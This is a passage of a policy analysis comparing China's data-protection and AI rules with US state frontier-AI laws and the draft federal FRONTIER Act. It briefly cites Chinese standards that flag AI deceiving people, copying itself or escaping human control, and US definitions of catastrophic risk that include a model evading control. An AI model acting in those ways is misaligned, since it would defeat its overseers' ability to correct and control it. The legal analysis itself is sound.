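The larger fines protect individuals rather than the state, probably because officials have other ways to protect important data. They can refuse an export or order a company to stop handling the data, so they rely less on punishing it afterwards. This fits the premise that harms to individuals and harms to state security need different tools, although the personal information law also has some controls that apply before any harm occurs, such as compulsory audits.

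The separation burdens companies that hold both kinds of data. The draft of the 2026 measures would have let them reuse a risk assessment where it overlapped with an audit of their personal information, but the final version omitted this. According to Geopolitechs, the State Council's regulation still calls for closer links between the two reviews, but nobody has written rules that would let one count towards the other.

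### One hospital's records

Suppose a private hospital in Beijing holds the records of 150,000 patients, and a clerk sends one patient's psychiatric diagnosis to the patient's employer, who dismisses the patient. The diagnosis is sensitive personal information, so the patient can complain to regulators or sue the hospital for compensation, and the hospital must show that it was not at fault. The leak has no consequences under the important data rules, because it harmed only one citizen.

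The hospital then agrees to send all 150,000 records to a foreign company that wants to train a diagnostic AI model. The hospital must tell each patient who will receive the records, why, and how to exercise their rights against the recipient. It must also obtain each patient's separate consent. If 20,000 patients refuse, it must leave their records out.

A hospital that sends many patients' records abroad also needs the state's permission. The Beijing municipal government's *中国（北京）自由贸易试验区、国家服务业扩大开放综合示范区数据出境管理清单（负面清单）（2025 版）* lists the data that businesses in the city's free-trade zones need clearance to export. In general, anyone who sends abroad the sensitive information of more than 10,000 people in a year needs a state security assessment. A hospital sending fewer records could usually file a standard contract with officials or obtain a certificate instead.

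The Beijing list also classes medical records of more than 100,000 people as important data. Its medical sections apply to makers of drugs and devices, so they would bind a device company exporting the same records but would only indicate how officials might treat the hospital's records. If the health authorities confirmed those records as important data, the hospital would have to send the state yearly risk reports even if it never exported anything.

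At this point the patients and the state each have a veto over the export. The state can refuse even if all the patients agree, and its approval does not allow the hospital to include the records of a patient who objected. If the hospital removes all identifying details so that nobody can restore them, the records stop being personal information and the patients lose their veto. The state may still have one, because a large anonymous database can show how common a disease is or where medical supplies are short. Both a security law and a law protecting identifiable people are therefore needed to address this danger as well as harms like the patient's lost job.

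### When personal information becomes a security matter

In 2021, Hong Yanqing, a law professor who helped draft many of China's data standards, gave a theoretical reason for the important data track. As Livingston summarises it, Hong argued that a company's data is often worth more to the country, society and individuals than to the company itself, and that a leak may also hurt them more. He therefore wanted governments to consider whose interests data could affect rather than who holds it. He concluded that the state must decide "from the top down" because a single company cannot see all those interests.

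This resembles Shavell's point that regulation works better when officials know more about a danger than the people who create it. A map company may not know which roads on its maps lead to a missile base. But Hong's main example is weaker. Hong said that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that used data taken from Facebook users, influenced the Brexit referendum and the 2016 American presidential election. Britain's data protection regulator later found that the firm had not taken part in the referendum campaign beyond initial enquiries. The data was also personal information, which British and American law already protected.

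The example shows why Hong's approach cannot keep the two tracks apart. One person's list of favourite pages reveals a little about that person, but millions of such lists might help a foreign government influence an election. If regulators judge data by the interests it affects, the same records can belong on both tracks.

To deal with this overlap, Article 28 of the State Council's regulation places two sets of duties written for important data on any company that handles the personal information of more than 10 million people. The company must appoint a senior manager and a department for data security. If a merger, break-up or bankruptcy could endanger the data, it must also report its plans for the data to officials. Article 28 does not classify the information as important data or require the annual risk reports.

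Under the 2026 guide for financial information companies, personal information becomes important data when a collection covers the basic details of 10 million users, the transactions of 1 million, or the biometric data, such as faces or fingerprints, of 100,000. 段 and colleagues explain that this is because very large collections no longer concern individual interests alone. An earlier draft would have automatically classified the largest collections, such as the basic details of 100 million people, as "core data", which is regulated still more strictly. The agencies dropped that rule, so officials must now judge such cases individually.

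A threshold based on the number of people is easy to enforce, and large datasets do carry a distinct risk. A foreign intelligence service could search 10 million records for soldiers, officials or people with debts, which it could not do with a single file. The United States has accepted similar reasoning in its rule on transfers of bulk personal data to rival countries. But any exact number is a crude test. A company with records on 9 million people falls below Article 28's threshold, and a small clinic that treats the country's senior military officers could hold more dangerous information than a shoe shop with 11 million customers.

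The thresholds also vary for reasons unrelated to danger. Beijing's list generally requires a state assessment once a company exports sensitive information about 10,000 people in a year. For data used to train or test AI, the threshold is 100,000 people for text and 50,000 for audio and images. These higher thresholds make exports easier for AI developers, but the information in a medical note is just as sensitive when it is used to train a model, and the patients still have their right to refuse.

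### Vague definitions and the official reply

Companies' main complaint is that they cannot tell what counts as important data. The law firm DLA Piper calls the statutory definition "notoriously broad", and the Beijing lawyer Li (2025), in *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region*, blames a lack of consistent and detailed guidance. Bird, Li and Xu (2024), in *Divergent approaches to the categorisation of 'important data' in China*, describe three authorities that chose different methods within a few weeks. The industry ministry told companies to file yearly assessments of their important data without defining the term. A district of Shanghai listed data that companies could send abroad freely, while Tianjin listed data that needed clearance.

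The Cyberspace Administration of China, the main internet regulator, replied with two sets of answers in April and May 2025. According to China Briefing's *Cross-Border Data Transfers Official Q&A (II)* (2025), a company does nothing wrong by failing to declare important data if its sector has no published standard and no official has told it to declare. It can also export data without the important data assessment if officials have neither notified it that the data is important nor announced this publicly. Once they do either, the company has two months to apply for an assessment if it wants to keep exporting.

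This reply protects companies from a vague law but somewhat weakens security. Dangerous data may leave the country before officials have listed it, and a later notice cannot bring it back. Companies also have little reason to report their data voluntarily. DLA Piper advises them to be careful before making a formal report, because once a regulator agrees that the data is important, they must use more secure systems, pay for yearly audits and seek approval for exports.

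China's delays fell on the opposite track from the EU's. Missing standards delayed the EU's hiring rules, while its rules for general-purpose models started on time. In China, the security track was delayed by missing catalogues, but the personal information law could apply from its first day because companies and courts could use its definition without waiting for officials. China's separate laws let one track advance without the other, but so did the EU's separate tiers. In both places, it seems to matter more whether a rule depends on technical details that nobody has written yet.

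The free-trade zones have since supplied many of those details. By July 2026 several had published lists that pair each category of data with the conditions that make it important, such as how many people it covers or how precise it is. DLA Piper considers these lists the clearest guidance so far. Beijing's list covers nine industries. For cars, it includes pictures taken near military sites and data showing how a region's charging network operates. For AI, it includes algorithm source code and valuable test data.

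The lists formally apply only to exports by organisations registered in the zones, and they vary from place to place. They show that important data now covers much more than defence. DLA Piper notes that Guangxi's list covers scripts and training materials for selling goods by live video if they reflect China's language, history, customs and "national values". Officials could defend some of these entries as protecting the economy or social stability, but few readers would call a sales script a matter of state security. Such a broad category gives regulators a great deal of power over ordinary businesses.

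### One agency on both tracks

China has separate statutes for personal information and important data, but the authorities responsible for them partly overlap. The Cyberspace Administration coordinates enforcement of the personal information law and supervision of network data security, and it assesses exports of both kinds of data. Industry regulators classify important data, and the police also have powers.

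Most of China's data export assessments concern only personal information, even though the procedure protects national security. In April 2025 answers translated in SESEC's *Part 2—Q&A on China's Data Export Security Management Policies*, the agency said it had completed 298 assessments by March 2025, of which 44 involved important data. The other 254, or 85%, must have concerned personal information alone, because those are the only two kinds of data that need an assessment.

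Of the 44 projects with important data, seven failed, or 15.9%. The projects contained 509 items of data, and the agency allowed 325 of them, or 63.9%, to leave China. The gap between the two rates suggests either that the failed projects were unusually large or that officials removed items from projects they otherwise approved. The agency presented the figures as evidence that companies can export important data. The figures exclude companies that never applied, and the total was only 13 higher than at the end of 2024, according to MLex's *China unveils important data security review pass rates in policy update* (2025).

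Didi, a ride-hailing company, shows what can happen when one agency has both jobs. In July 2021, days after Didi sold shares in New York, the Cyberspace Administration opened a national security review of the company. A year later it fined Didi 8.026 billion yuan, about $1.2 billion, under all three laws. The agency published a list of privacy violations, including the excessive collection of about 107 million items of passengers' facial data, but kept its national security findings secret. The fine was probably based on the personal information law, since the maximum under the Data Security Law was 10 million yuan. An agency with only security powers could not have imposed a comparable penalty, but outsiders cannot tell how much of the fine was for harm to passengers.

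The multitask model predicts that such an agency will neglect one of its goals, but China offers some evidence against this. Jia argues that Chinese leaders adopted privacy law largely because scandals over stolen and misused data had angered the public. Protecting individuals from companies and criminals makes the government look like their defender, so an agency concerned with stability has its own reason to do it. Prosecutors also share the work, and their public interest cases on personal information rose from 147 in 2019 to 2,276 in 2021, and to 5,188 in the first nine months of 2022. The increase may reflect political priorities more than the merits of the structure, since prosecutors could drop these cases as quickly as they took them up.

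### How far the personal information law binds the state

The Personal Information Protection Law covers state bodies as well as companies. State bodies may process personal information only within their legal powers and as far as their duties require. Images from cameras in public places may be used only for public security unless the people in them separately consent to another use. On paper, this goes further than the EU AI Act, which entirely excludes states' national security work.

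The exceptions are wide, however. A state body does not need consent for processing that its legal duties require, and it does not have to tell people about the processing if another law requires secrecy or if telling them would hinder its work. Jia cites the legal scholar Jamie Horsley's view that this would almost certainly cover national security and policing. In *How will China's Privacy Law Apply to the Chinese State?* (DigiChina, 2021), Horsley described the draft law's application to state bodies as largely an aspiration. Courts cannot hear lawsuits against the government over defence or foreign policy, and they are reluctant to judge national security matters.

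The remedies are also weaker than those against companies. If a state body breaks the rules, its superiors order it to correct the problem and discipline the officials responsible, but the large fines do not apply. In August 2023 Jia searched the national database of court decisions for the law's name and found 165 entries. Of these, 83 were criminal cases, 50 were civil and only one was administrative, the category for lawsuits against government bodies. The database is incomplete, so the true number may be higher.

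Prosecutors have had some success with local governments. A county agricultural bureau in Jiangxi province published the identity numbers, addresses and bank accounts of more than 1,000 farmers while announcing machinery subsidies, and removed the details after prosecutors asked it to correct the mistake. Jia finds that state bodies typically get into trouble for careless publication of this kind rather than for surveillance. When individuals have challenged public authorities or public health rules directly, courts have sometimes put the public interest first. Beijing's high court refused to reopen a claim against a residents' committee, reasoning that the Civil Code imposes no liability for processing information to protect the public interest.

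The hospital's patients would therefore have more protection against misuse of their records by the hospital than by the police. A patient could demand an explanation from the hospital, sue it, and make it prove that it was not at fault. The police could obtain the same psychiatric file for an investigation without the patient's consent, and might never have to tell the patient. The patient could complain to the police's superiors, but only after finding out.

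## How China's AI rules and draft AI laws handle the two harms

China separates the two harms in its data laws but not in its AI rules. Personal information and important data each have their own statute, while the main regulation on generative AI puts discrimination, privacy and threats to the state in one list of duties. A single security assessment then tests for all of them.

### The 2023 measures on generative AI

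The Cyberspace Administration and six other state bodies issued the regulation in July 2023, and it took effect that August. Article 4 of the Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) requires providers to:

- keep out banned content, such as incitement to overthrow the socialist system, separatism, terrorism, obscenity and false information;
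- prevent discrimination, for example by ethnicity, sex, age or health, when they design algorithms and choose training data;
- respect intellectual property and compete fairly;
- respect other people's health, reputation, privacy and personal information;
- make their services more transparent and accurate.

The measures leave most penalties to existing statutes, so the split between the data laws also applies when a provider breaks the measures. A chatbot company that leaked its users' conversations would face penalties under the Personal Information Protection Law, while one that mishandled important data would face them under the Data Security Law.

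The measures apply only to services that generate content for the public. They do not cover an employer that uses a generative model internally to sort CVs, so a rejected applicant must rely on the personal information law's rights over automated decisions. They also do not cover a developer that never releases its model, even if the model could plan an attack on a power grid. The EU AI Act, by contrast, can cover a model with systemic risk that its developer uses only internally.

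Article 17 applies prior controls only to services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization", which must undergo a security assessment and file details of their algorithms with the authorities. Officials interpret this phrase broadly, and hundreds of services have filed. But the condition concerns a service's influence on the public, so neither unfair hiring nor a threat to infrastructure would trigger it.

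### What the security assessment tests

The Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard in force since November 2025, explains how to carry out the assessment. It lists 31 risks in five groups. Under its suggested method, a company writes at least 2,000 test questions, with a minimum number for each risk.

| Group of risks | Example | Number of risks | Minimum questions |
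|---|---|---|---|
| State power, public order and other banned content | Inciting separatism | 8 | 400 |
| Discrimination | Bias against older people | 9 | 450 |
| Commercial wrongs | Disclosing trade secrets | 5 | 100 |
| Personal rights | Invading someone's privacy | 7 | 140 |
| Accuracy in sensitive services | Wrong medical information | 2 | 40 |

The minimums add up to 1,130 questions, and the company can decide what the remaining questions cover. Testers put at least 1,000 of the questions to the model, and at least 90% of its answers must be free of all 31 risks. In a separate test, the model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should not answer and no more than 5% of the questions it should answer. The questions it should answer must include some about China's political system, history and national heroes, so a company cannot pass by making its chatbot refuse every question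 on a sensitive subject.

More than half of the risks concern discrimination or personal rights, so the assessment covers more than censorship. However, it examines what a model writes, while a rejected job applicant's complaint is about a decision. A chatbot that refuses to insult older workers may still rank their CVs lower. The pass mark also applies to the questions as a whole. If a company wrote 2,000 questions and only 50 concerned age discrimination, its model could fail all 50 and still score 97.5%.

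The standard has no category for help with weapons or cyberattacks, or for loss of human control. A tester might count instructions for blacking out a city as content that endangers national security, but the standard doesn't require the company to test whether its model gives them. A 90% pass mark would be a poor safeguard anyway, since an attacker may need only one useful answer in ten. The word *anquan*, which can mean either safety or security, partly explains these omissions. The standard's English translators mostly chose "safety" because they thought the text dealt mainly with accidents and unforeseen problems rather than deliberate abuse.

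An earlier document from TC260, the committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards, went further. *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024) asked companies to watch for AI that could deceive people or copy itself, and mentioned the use of AI to write malware or make biological and chemical weapons. The national standard grew out of this document but left that passage out.

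This supports the common observation that Chinese regulators focus mainly on information security and content. The academics Zou and Zhang likewise describe the 2023 measures as aimed particularly at the safety and security of information content. This combined regime addresses discrimination and threats to the government's authority but neglects catastrophic misuse. The list was shaped by the state's own idea of its security, which in 2023 centred on what people might read.

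### Growing attention to frontier risk

Chinese officials have paid more attention to dangerous capabilities since then, mostly in documents that do not bind companies. TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework, published in September 2024 and revised a year later, covers both the misuse of AI to make weapons and the loss of human control. TC260 has also set up a working group on AI safety. The committee's 2026 work plan made the safety of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) one of six priorities.

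The committee's 90-page report on agents identifies 11 threats and proposes eight new standards. Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation that belongs to the working group, writes in its newsletter *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026) that the report deals mainly with immediate problems such as data leaks and unauthorised use of tools. But the report also recommends limits on agents' autonomy and ways for people to intervene, which Concordia AI takes as a sign of some concern about losing control.

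In April 2026 the industry ministry and nine other bodies issued a binding rule that requires universities, research institutes and companies to set up ethics committees to review AI projects before they proceed. Certain high-risk projects also need a second review by experts. The rule partly closes the gap that the 2023 measures left for unreleased models. Its strength will depend on the reviewers, who may work for the institution running the project or for a service centre that the institution chose.

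### Article 20 and the rules on AI companions

China's legislature added an article on AI, Article 20, to the Cybersecurity Law through an amendment in force since January 2026. Xinhua's *China weighs draft amendment to cybersecurity law* (2025) reported that the draft promised state support for research and computing infrastructure, better ethical standards, and stronger monitoring of security risks. The Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* points out that Article 20 sets no detailed duties but gives later regulations a basis in statute. The article mentions neither discrimination nor compensation, so it gives individuals nothing they could use in court.

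Individuals gained more from rules on AI companions, services that offer people continuous emotional interaction. The Cyberspace Administration and four other agencies issued the rules in April 2026. Since 15 July, companies may not offer minors virtual partners or virtual family members, and they need a parent's consent before children under 14 can use their services. They must also provide separate modes for different age groups.

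The final rules were also looser than the December 2025 draft. They exclude tutoring programs and office assistants, and they drop the draft's requirement that a person take over the conversation when a user seems suicidal. Instead, they require only "necessary intervention measures" and contact with a guardian or emergency contact. The draft's list of banned content covered both harms, beginning with material that endangers national security and later including the encouragement of suicide.

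China may give cyberbullying its own statute. AsiaOne's *China releases draft cyberbullying law covering AI-enabled abuse* (2026) reports that the Cyberspace Administration published the draft in July. China is therefore separating some individual harms from the rest of its AI rules, but it is doing so by product and type of abuse, much as Wang, Barocas and colleagues recommend, and the same agency remains in charge. The companion rules went from draft to taking effect in about seven months, while a general AI law has taken much longer.

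### Scholars' drafts of a national AI law

Several groups of Chinese legal scholars have drafted their own versions of that law. None is official, but they show how experts in Chinese law would handle the two harms.

The Chinese Academy of Social Sciences' *Artificial Intelligence Law, Model Law v. 1.0 (Expert Suggestion Draft)* (2023) relies on licensing. A new national AI office would keep a "Negative List" of products and services, and a company would need a permit even to begin research on one of them. The office would normally have 45 days to decide, and the person in charge of the company would have to be a Chinese citizen. Providers of unlisted products and services would file basic information within ten working days of launch.

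The office would draw up the list by considering possible harm to national security, the public interest, individuals and the economy. A hiring tool and a model able to attack power grids could therefore need the same permit. Most of the conditions, such as secure data systems and emergency plans, suit the power-grid model better than the hiring tool. The main safeguards for fairness would be an ethics review and a general duty to prevent bias.

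The draft does use different tools once harm has occurred. Someone whose rights an AI system infringed could claim damages from a company that had neglected its duties, unless the company proved it was not at fault. Prosecutors could also sue on behalf of large groups. The state would carry out a separate security review of activities that might affect national security, and its decision would be final.

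The second draft came from a group led by Zhang Linghan of the China University of Political Science and Law. *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) drops the general licence and imposes extra duties on "critical AI". That category combines AI in critical infrastructure, AI that greatly affects people's life, freedom or dignity, and foundation models above a certain size. Providers of all three would have to register, assess security risks every year and prepare for emergencies.

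Individuals would have a chapter of rights that applied whether or not the AI was critical. A rejected job applicant could ask for an explanation, refuse a decision made by a machine alone, and have a person make it again. Employers could not dismiss workers solely on the basis of AI. Compensation, however, would depend on the category. A provider of critical AI would have to prove that it was not at fault, whereas someone harmed by ordinary AI would have to show that the provider had broken the law. If hiring software did not count as critical, the applicant would bear that burden because of a classification designed partly for power stations and very large models.

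The draft also requires developers of general-purpose AI to align their systems with human values, test them regularly and report the results. But it exempts free and open-source AI from the whole law. The exemption would help small developers, but it could cover downloadable models like those that did best in the Frenos tests of planned attacks on industrial systems.

Nanjing University scholars published the most recent of the three drafts in April 2026. It has 13 pages, while the other two have about 30 each. Its lead author, Chen Kun, had argued in 2025 for four separate statutes: a short basic law and laws on risk, innovation and the public sector's use of AI. The Nanjing draft is the basic law and leaves the details to later rules.

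Chen's plan does not separate individual harms from state security harms. According to Concordia AI, the draft's banned uses include terrorism, harm to national security, large-scale unlawful discrimination and serious violations of dignity. Its high-risk category covers critical infrastructure as well as employment, education and health care. The planned statute on risk would presumably cover both harms. The plan's law on the public sector could help individuals most, because people now have weaker remedies against state bodies than against companies.

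| | Both harms | Mainly individual harms | Mainly state security harms or catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese Academy of Social Sciences | Permits for listed products; risk controls for foundation models | Explanations; damages; prosecutors' lawsuits | Security review with a final decision |
| Zhang and colleagues | Extra duties for critical AI | Chapter of rights; damages; prosecutors' lawsuits | Testing and alignment of general-purpose AI |
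| Nanjing draft | Banned uses and high-risk category | Rights for affected people; limits on the state's use of AI | No separate tool; details left to later rules |

All three drafts thus keep both harms in one law and one risk category, but give individuals additional rights. *中國人工智能立法* (2026), an essay by a Chinese critic in the Hong Kong journal *Twenty-First Century*, objects to grouping harms together in this way. It argues that people who call for early, strict and comprehensive regulation often treat discrimination, loss of privacy and loss of control as parts of a single danger, although AI systems differ in their abilities and uses. It proposes matching regulation to those differences, which would not necessarily lead to separate laws for individual harms and state security harms.

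### The wait for an official text

The State Council, China's cabinet, announced in 2023 that it would work towards an AI law, according to DigiChina's *Analyzing an Expert Proposal for China's Artificial Intelligence Law* (2023). In its 2025 work plan, it promised only to promote legislative work on AI. In its May 2026 plan, it promised to speed up "comprehensive legislation". The journalist Phoebe Zhang describes this, in *What do China's plans for 'comprehensive' new AI law mean*, as the first confirmation that China was drawing up such a law. But the 2026 plan, as translated in China IP Law Update's *China State Council's 2026 Legislative Work Plan* (2026), lists no AI law among the 14 drafts due to go to the legislature or among those in preparation.

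Chinese commentators disagree about how soon to pass a national AI law. In April 2026 two articles in state media argued that conditions were not ripe and that a systematic law would be too rigid for a fast-moving technology. In China Daily's *AI governance calls for effective legislation* (2026), Zhi Zhenfeng, of the academy that produced the 2023 model law, and Dai Xin of Peking University take a middle position, favouring precise rules for particular sectors first and a national law once conditions allow. They also want the legislature to turn the existing rules on algorithm filing and security assessments into higher-level law when appropriate, which could make the current mixing of individual and state security harms permanent.

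No official draft had appeared by early November. Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) reports that Wang Ruomeng, an official at the state planning commission, promised on 3 November to speed up a "basic, comprehensive" law, along with rules for data, computing power and important uses of AI. Scholars at Zhejiang University had published another proposal in October.

The legislature's standing committee met that same week without passing an AI law. According to People's Daily's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026), the committee ratified an agreement to create a World AI Cooperation Organization and adopted a law on public-interest lawsuits by prosecutors. Prosecutors already bring many such cases over personal information, so the new law may help people harmed by AI more than Article 20 does.

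## Frontier-risk laws in the United States

Three American states have passed AI laws that deal only with catastrophic risk, whereas Chinese lawmakers have so far kept individual and state security harms in one set of rules. California's law is in force, and New York's and Illinois's take effect on 1 January 2027. These laws come closest to what supporters of separation want, because they do not regulate hiring, credit or the use of personal data. They apply only to frontier developers, the few companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations.

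### From SB 1047 to three state laws

California's first attempt, SB 1047, passed the legislature in August 2024. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations at a cost of more than $100 million. Developers would have had to hire auditors every year, keep the ability to shut a model down completely, and hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as a cyberattack causing mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, objecting that it targeted only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether people would use a system in high-risk settings or for critical decisions.

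Newsom then asked a group of experts for advice, and their 2025 report emphasised transparency. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, also wrote a milder bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed exactly a year after the veto. Both bills dealt only with catastrophic risk, so a narrow subject was not enough to get a bill signed. The clearest difference between them was that SB 53 required less of developers, leaving out the audits, the shutdown requirement and the ban on releasing dangerous models.

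New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was narrowed in a similar way. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on condition that lawmakers amend it, and signed the amended version on 27 March 2026. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* reports that the act lost a yearly independent audit, a ban on releasing models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and a section protecting whistleblowers. The amendments also cut the largest fines by 90%, so a first violation can cost a developer at most $1 million instead of $10 million, and a later one $3 million instead of $30 million.

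Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, requires annual audits from 2028, unlike the other two states' laws. Otherwise it follows the same core template, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Capitol News Illinois reports that lawmakers estimate the three states make up about 40% of the American AI market, enough to create a national standard in practice.

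### The definition of catastrophic risk

New York and Illinois use California's definition of catastrophic risk, which the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* repeats in full. The definition covers a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, and that involves a model giving expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, committing crimes or carrying out cyberattacks without supervision, or escaping control.

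The two numbers measure the size of a possible disaster, not its likelihood. Developers must consider any "foreseeable and material" risk, but the law does not say how probable a material risk has to be. The hypothetical developer whose model has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing a $100 billion loss could reasonably argue that this risk is material or that it is not. The first version of the RAISE Act would have made this question easier to answer, but it would also have been a weaker law. According to policy analyst Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*, that version required the harm to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities, and a 1-in-1,000 risk could hardly meet that standard.

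The thresholds are political choices. SB 1047 used $500 million, and the first RAISE Act used 100 people. The $1 billion threshold counts only damage to property or loss of property. Property can be intangible, such as data, but a fall in share prices does not count. Much of the cost of a long blackout is lost wages and sales, which a court might not treat as property.

The single-incident condition is harder to interpret because the Illinois act does not define "incident". If a model working without supervision defrauded 100,000 people of $15,000 each, the losses would total $1.5 billion, but prosecutors could call this one incident while the developer's lawyers could call it 100,000. SB 1047 had partly addressed this problem by referring to a "series" of cyberattacks.

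SB 1047 would also have covered a model that gave a person precise instructions for attacking critical infrastructure. Its successors' narrower definitions omit this clause, so they may miss an attacker who only takes a model's advice. Tests of planned attacks on industrial systems have since made that danger more pressing.

Three exclusions narrow the definition further. The first excludes information that is publicly available in a substantially similar form outside AI models, such as chemistry textbook material repeated by a chatbot. It is less clear whether this exclusion applies when a model combines fragments from 200 published papers into a usable recipe, since only the fragments were public. The second excludes the federal government's lawful activities, so these laws, like the EU AI Act, do not cover military use of a model. The third excludes harm from a model combined with other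 software if the model did not materially contribute, which adds little to the main test.

A biased hiring tool meets no part of the definition. Even if it cost 300,000 applicants $5,000 each, or $1.5 billion in total, the harm would come from many separate decisions, lost wages are probably not property, and discrimination is not on the list of conduct. Legislators have separated the two harms, so these laws clearly do not apply to a company's treatment of job applicants. The EU's definition of systemic risk left open whether it covers such treatment.

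### Duties, deadlines and enforcers

Every frontier developer must report critical safety incidents and publish a short report when it releases a new model, covering basic facts such as the model's release date and intended uses. Those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year count as "large frontier developers" and must also publish and follow a safety framework, or plan for managing catastrophic risk. They must add risk assessments to their release reports and summarise the risks from internal models for officials, usually every three months.

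| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act, as amended) | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; frameworks and audits from January 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | Yes |
| Whistleblower rules specific to frontier AI | Yes | No | Yes |
| Body that receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security; attorney general |
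| Largest fine per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

California, New York and Illinois all shorten the deadline for reporting an incident to 24 hours when it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York and Illinois also forbid large developers to operate a frontier model in the state until they have filed an ownership statement and paid a fee that helps fund the regulator. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* adds that New York's new office can write further reporting rules, which California's agency cannot do.

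In Illinois, the theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, counts as a "critical safety incident" only if someone dies or suffers bodily injury as a result. Gluck records the same condition in the other two states. If a foreign intelligence service copied an American company's best model, these laws would not require the company to report the theft until someone was hurt. Such a theft is plainly a state security harm, but statutes designed around mass casualties mostly don't cover it. The EU's Code of Practice, by contrast, asks developers to report a stolen model within five days.

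Each state's attorney general enforces the law. New York and Illinois expressly bar private lawsuits, and California allows them only for employees who work on safety and suffer retaliation for reporting a danger. The Illinois act preserves remedies under other laws, so the victims of a disaster could still sue for negligence, though they would face the problems of proof and payment that Shavell identified. In California and Illinois, the fines for missing reports or frameworks apply only to large developers, so a smaller company that failed to report an incident would break the law without facing a fine.

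### Thin frameworks and small fines

California's law requires a framework but sets no standard for its quality. Gluck points out that neither California nor New York requires any particular test, so a developer need not check whether its model could help someone attack a power grid. In *Congress Should Do Something*, the legal researcher Bullock (2026) considers xAI's framework compliant even though it describes the company's safety practices briefly and in general terms. California has no realistic way to make xAI provide the detail that its competitors usually do.

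The penalties may even encourage vagueness. A large developer breaks the law if it fails to follow its own framework, so specific promises carry much more risk of punishment than general ones. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that OpenAI's framework called for. OpenAI replied that the framework required those safeguards only for models that could also work on their own for long periods. The dispute depended on the wording of OpenAI's own framework, and xAI's framework would have given critics fewer specific commitments to cite.

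A watchdog's accusation has no legal effect unless a state's attorney general takes it up, and until January 2027 only California's attorney general has a law of this kind to enforce. Outsiders will also find it hard to judge how well incident reporting works, because the states keep individual reports confidential and publish only anonymous summaries. New York will begin publishing these summaries in 2028 and Illinois in 2029.

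The fines are small compared with the cost of precautions, so the law itself gives developers little reason to keep an expensive promise. Suppose the imaginary developer promised in its framework to take the $20 million precaution and then quietly dropped it. California could fine it $1 million. If New York and Illinois also imposed their largest fines for a first violation, the total would be $3 million, and the company would still have saved $17 million. Prosecutors might count several violations, though, and bad publicity could cost the company more than the fines.

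Illinois's audits could reveal that a developer has broken a promise, but Bullock doubts that they will work well. The developer chooses and pays its auditor, so auditors may compete to be the least demanding. The act requires "demonstrated competence" and forbids payment that depends on the result, but it gives the state no explicit power to write more detailed rules. Bullock attributes the problem to state governments' lack of capacity to supervise highly technical audits of companies based elsewhere, rather than to the act's drafting.

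### The export-control order of June 2026

None of the three state laws lets officials suspend a model because it is dangerous, and in June 2026 the federal government had no suitable statute either. The Trump administration had become worried about the cyber capabilities of Anthropic's newest models, the Mythos class. On 12 June the Commerce Department used its export-control powers to bar Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to one of them, Fable 5. Export controls are meant to keep sensitive technology from foreign rivals, and American law can treat showing such technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export.

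Anthropic could not practically serve only Americans, so the order effectively forced it to withdraw the model from everyone. In all, two of its models went offline. They returned on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026).

The government had acted quickly without a dedicated law, but the order was poorly suited to the problem. It was based on users' nationality, although an American criminal could misuse a model as easily as a foreign one. It also cut off millions of harmless users for 19 days. Bullock takes no position on whether the danger justified the order, but objects that the government relied on "potentially legally questionable" powers not designed for AI and gave the company no due process.

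Bullock concludes that Congress should pass a federal law for frontier models. The White House had ordered a programme, led by the National Security Agency, to test the models' cyber capabilities before release, but it was voluntary.

### The FRONTIER Act's tiers and verifiers

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, had already circulated a 45-section draft called the Great American AI Act, some of it on schools and labour-market data. On 23 July 2026 they introduced its rules on frontier models as a separate bill (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). That bill, the *FRONTIER Act*, H.R. 9925 (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security and impose duties in three tiers, each adding to the one below.

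| Tier | Threshold | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or started training, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Reports on new models; incident reports within 72 hours |
| Large | Over the previous 36 months, revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Safety framework that meets federal minimum requirements; yearly audit of compliance; registration |
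| Very large | Over the same period, revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Continuing assessment by a licensed verifier, with a report at least every six months |

The spending test, unlike the states' revenue test, would cover a start-up that has raised billions but sells little. A company with no revenue would still avoid the upper tiers. The Under Secretary could raise the thresholds but not lower them. Raising them would keep companies from coming under the act as training becomes cheaper, but cheaper training also means that dangerous models will need less computing. If a model trained with 10^25 operations could be used to plan attacks on power grids, only Congress could bring its developer under the act.

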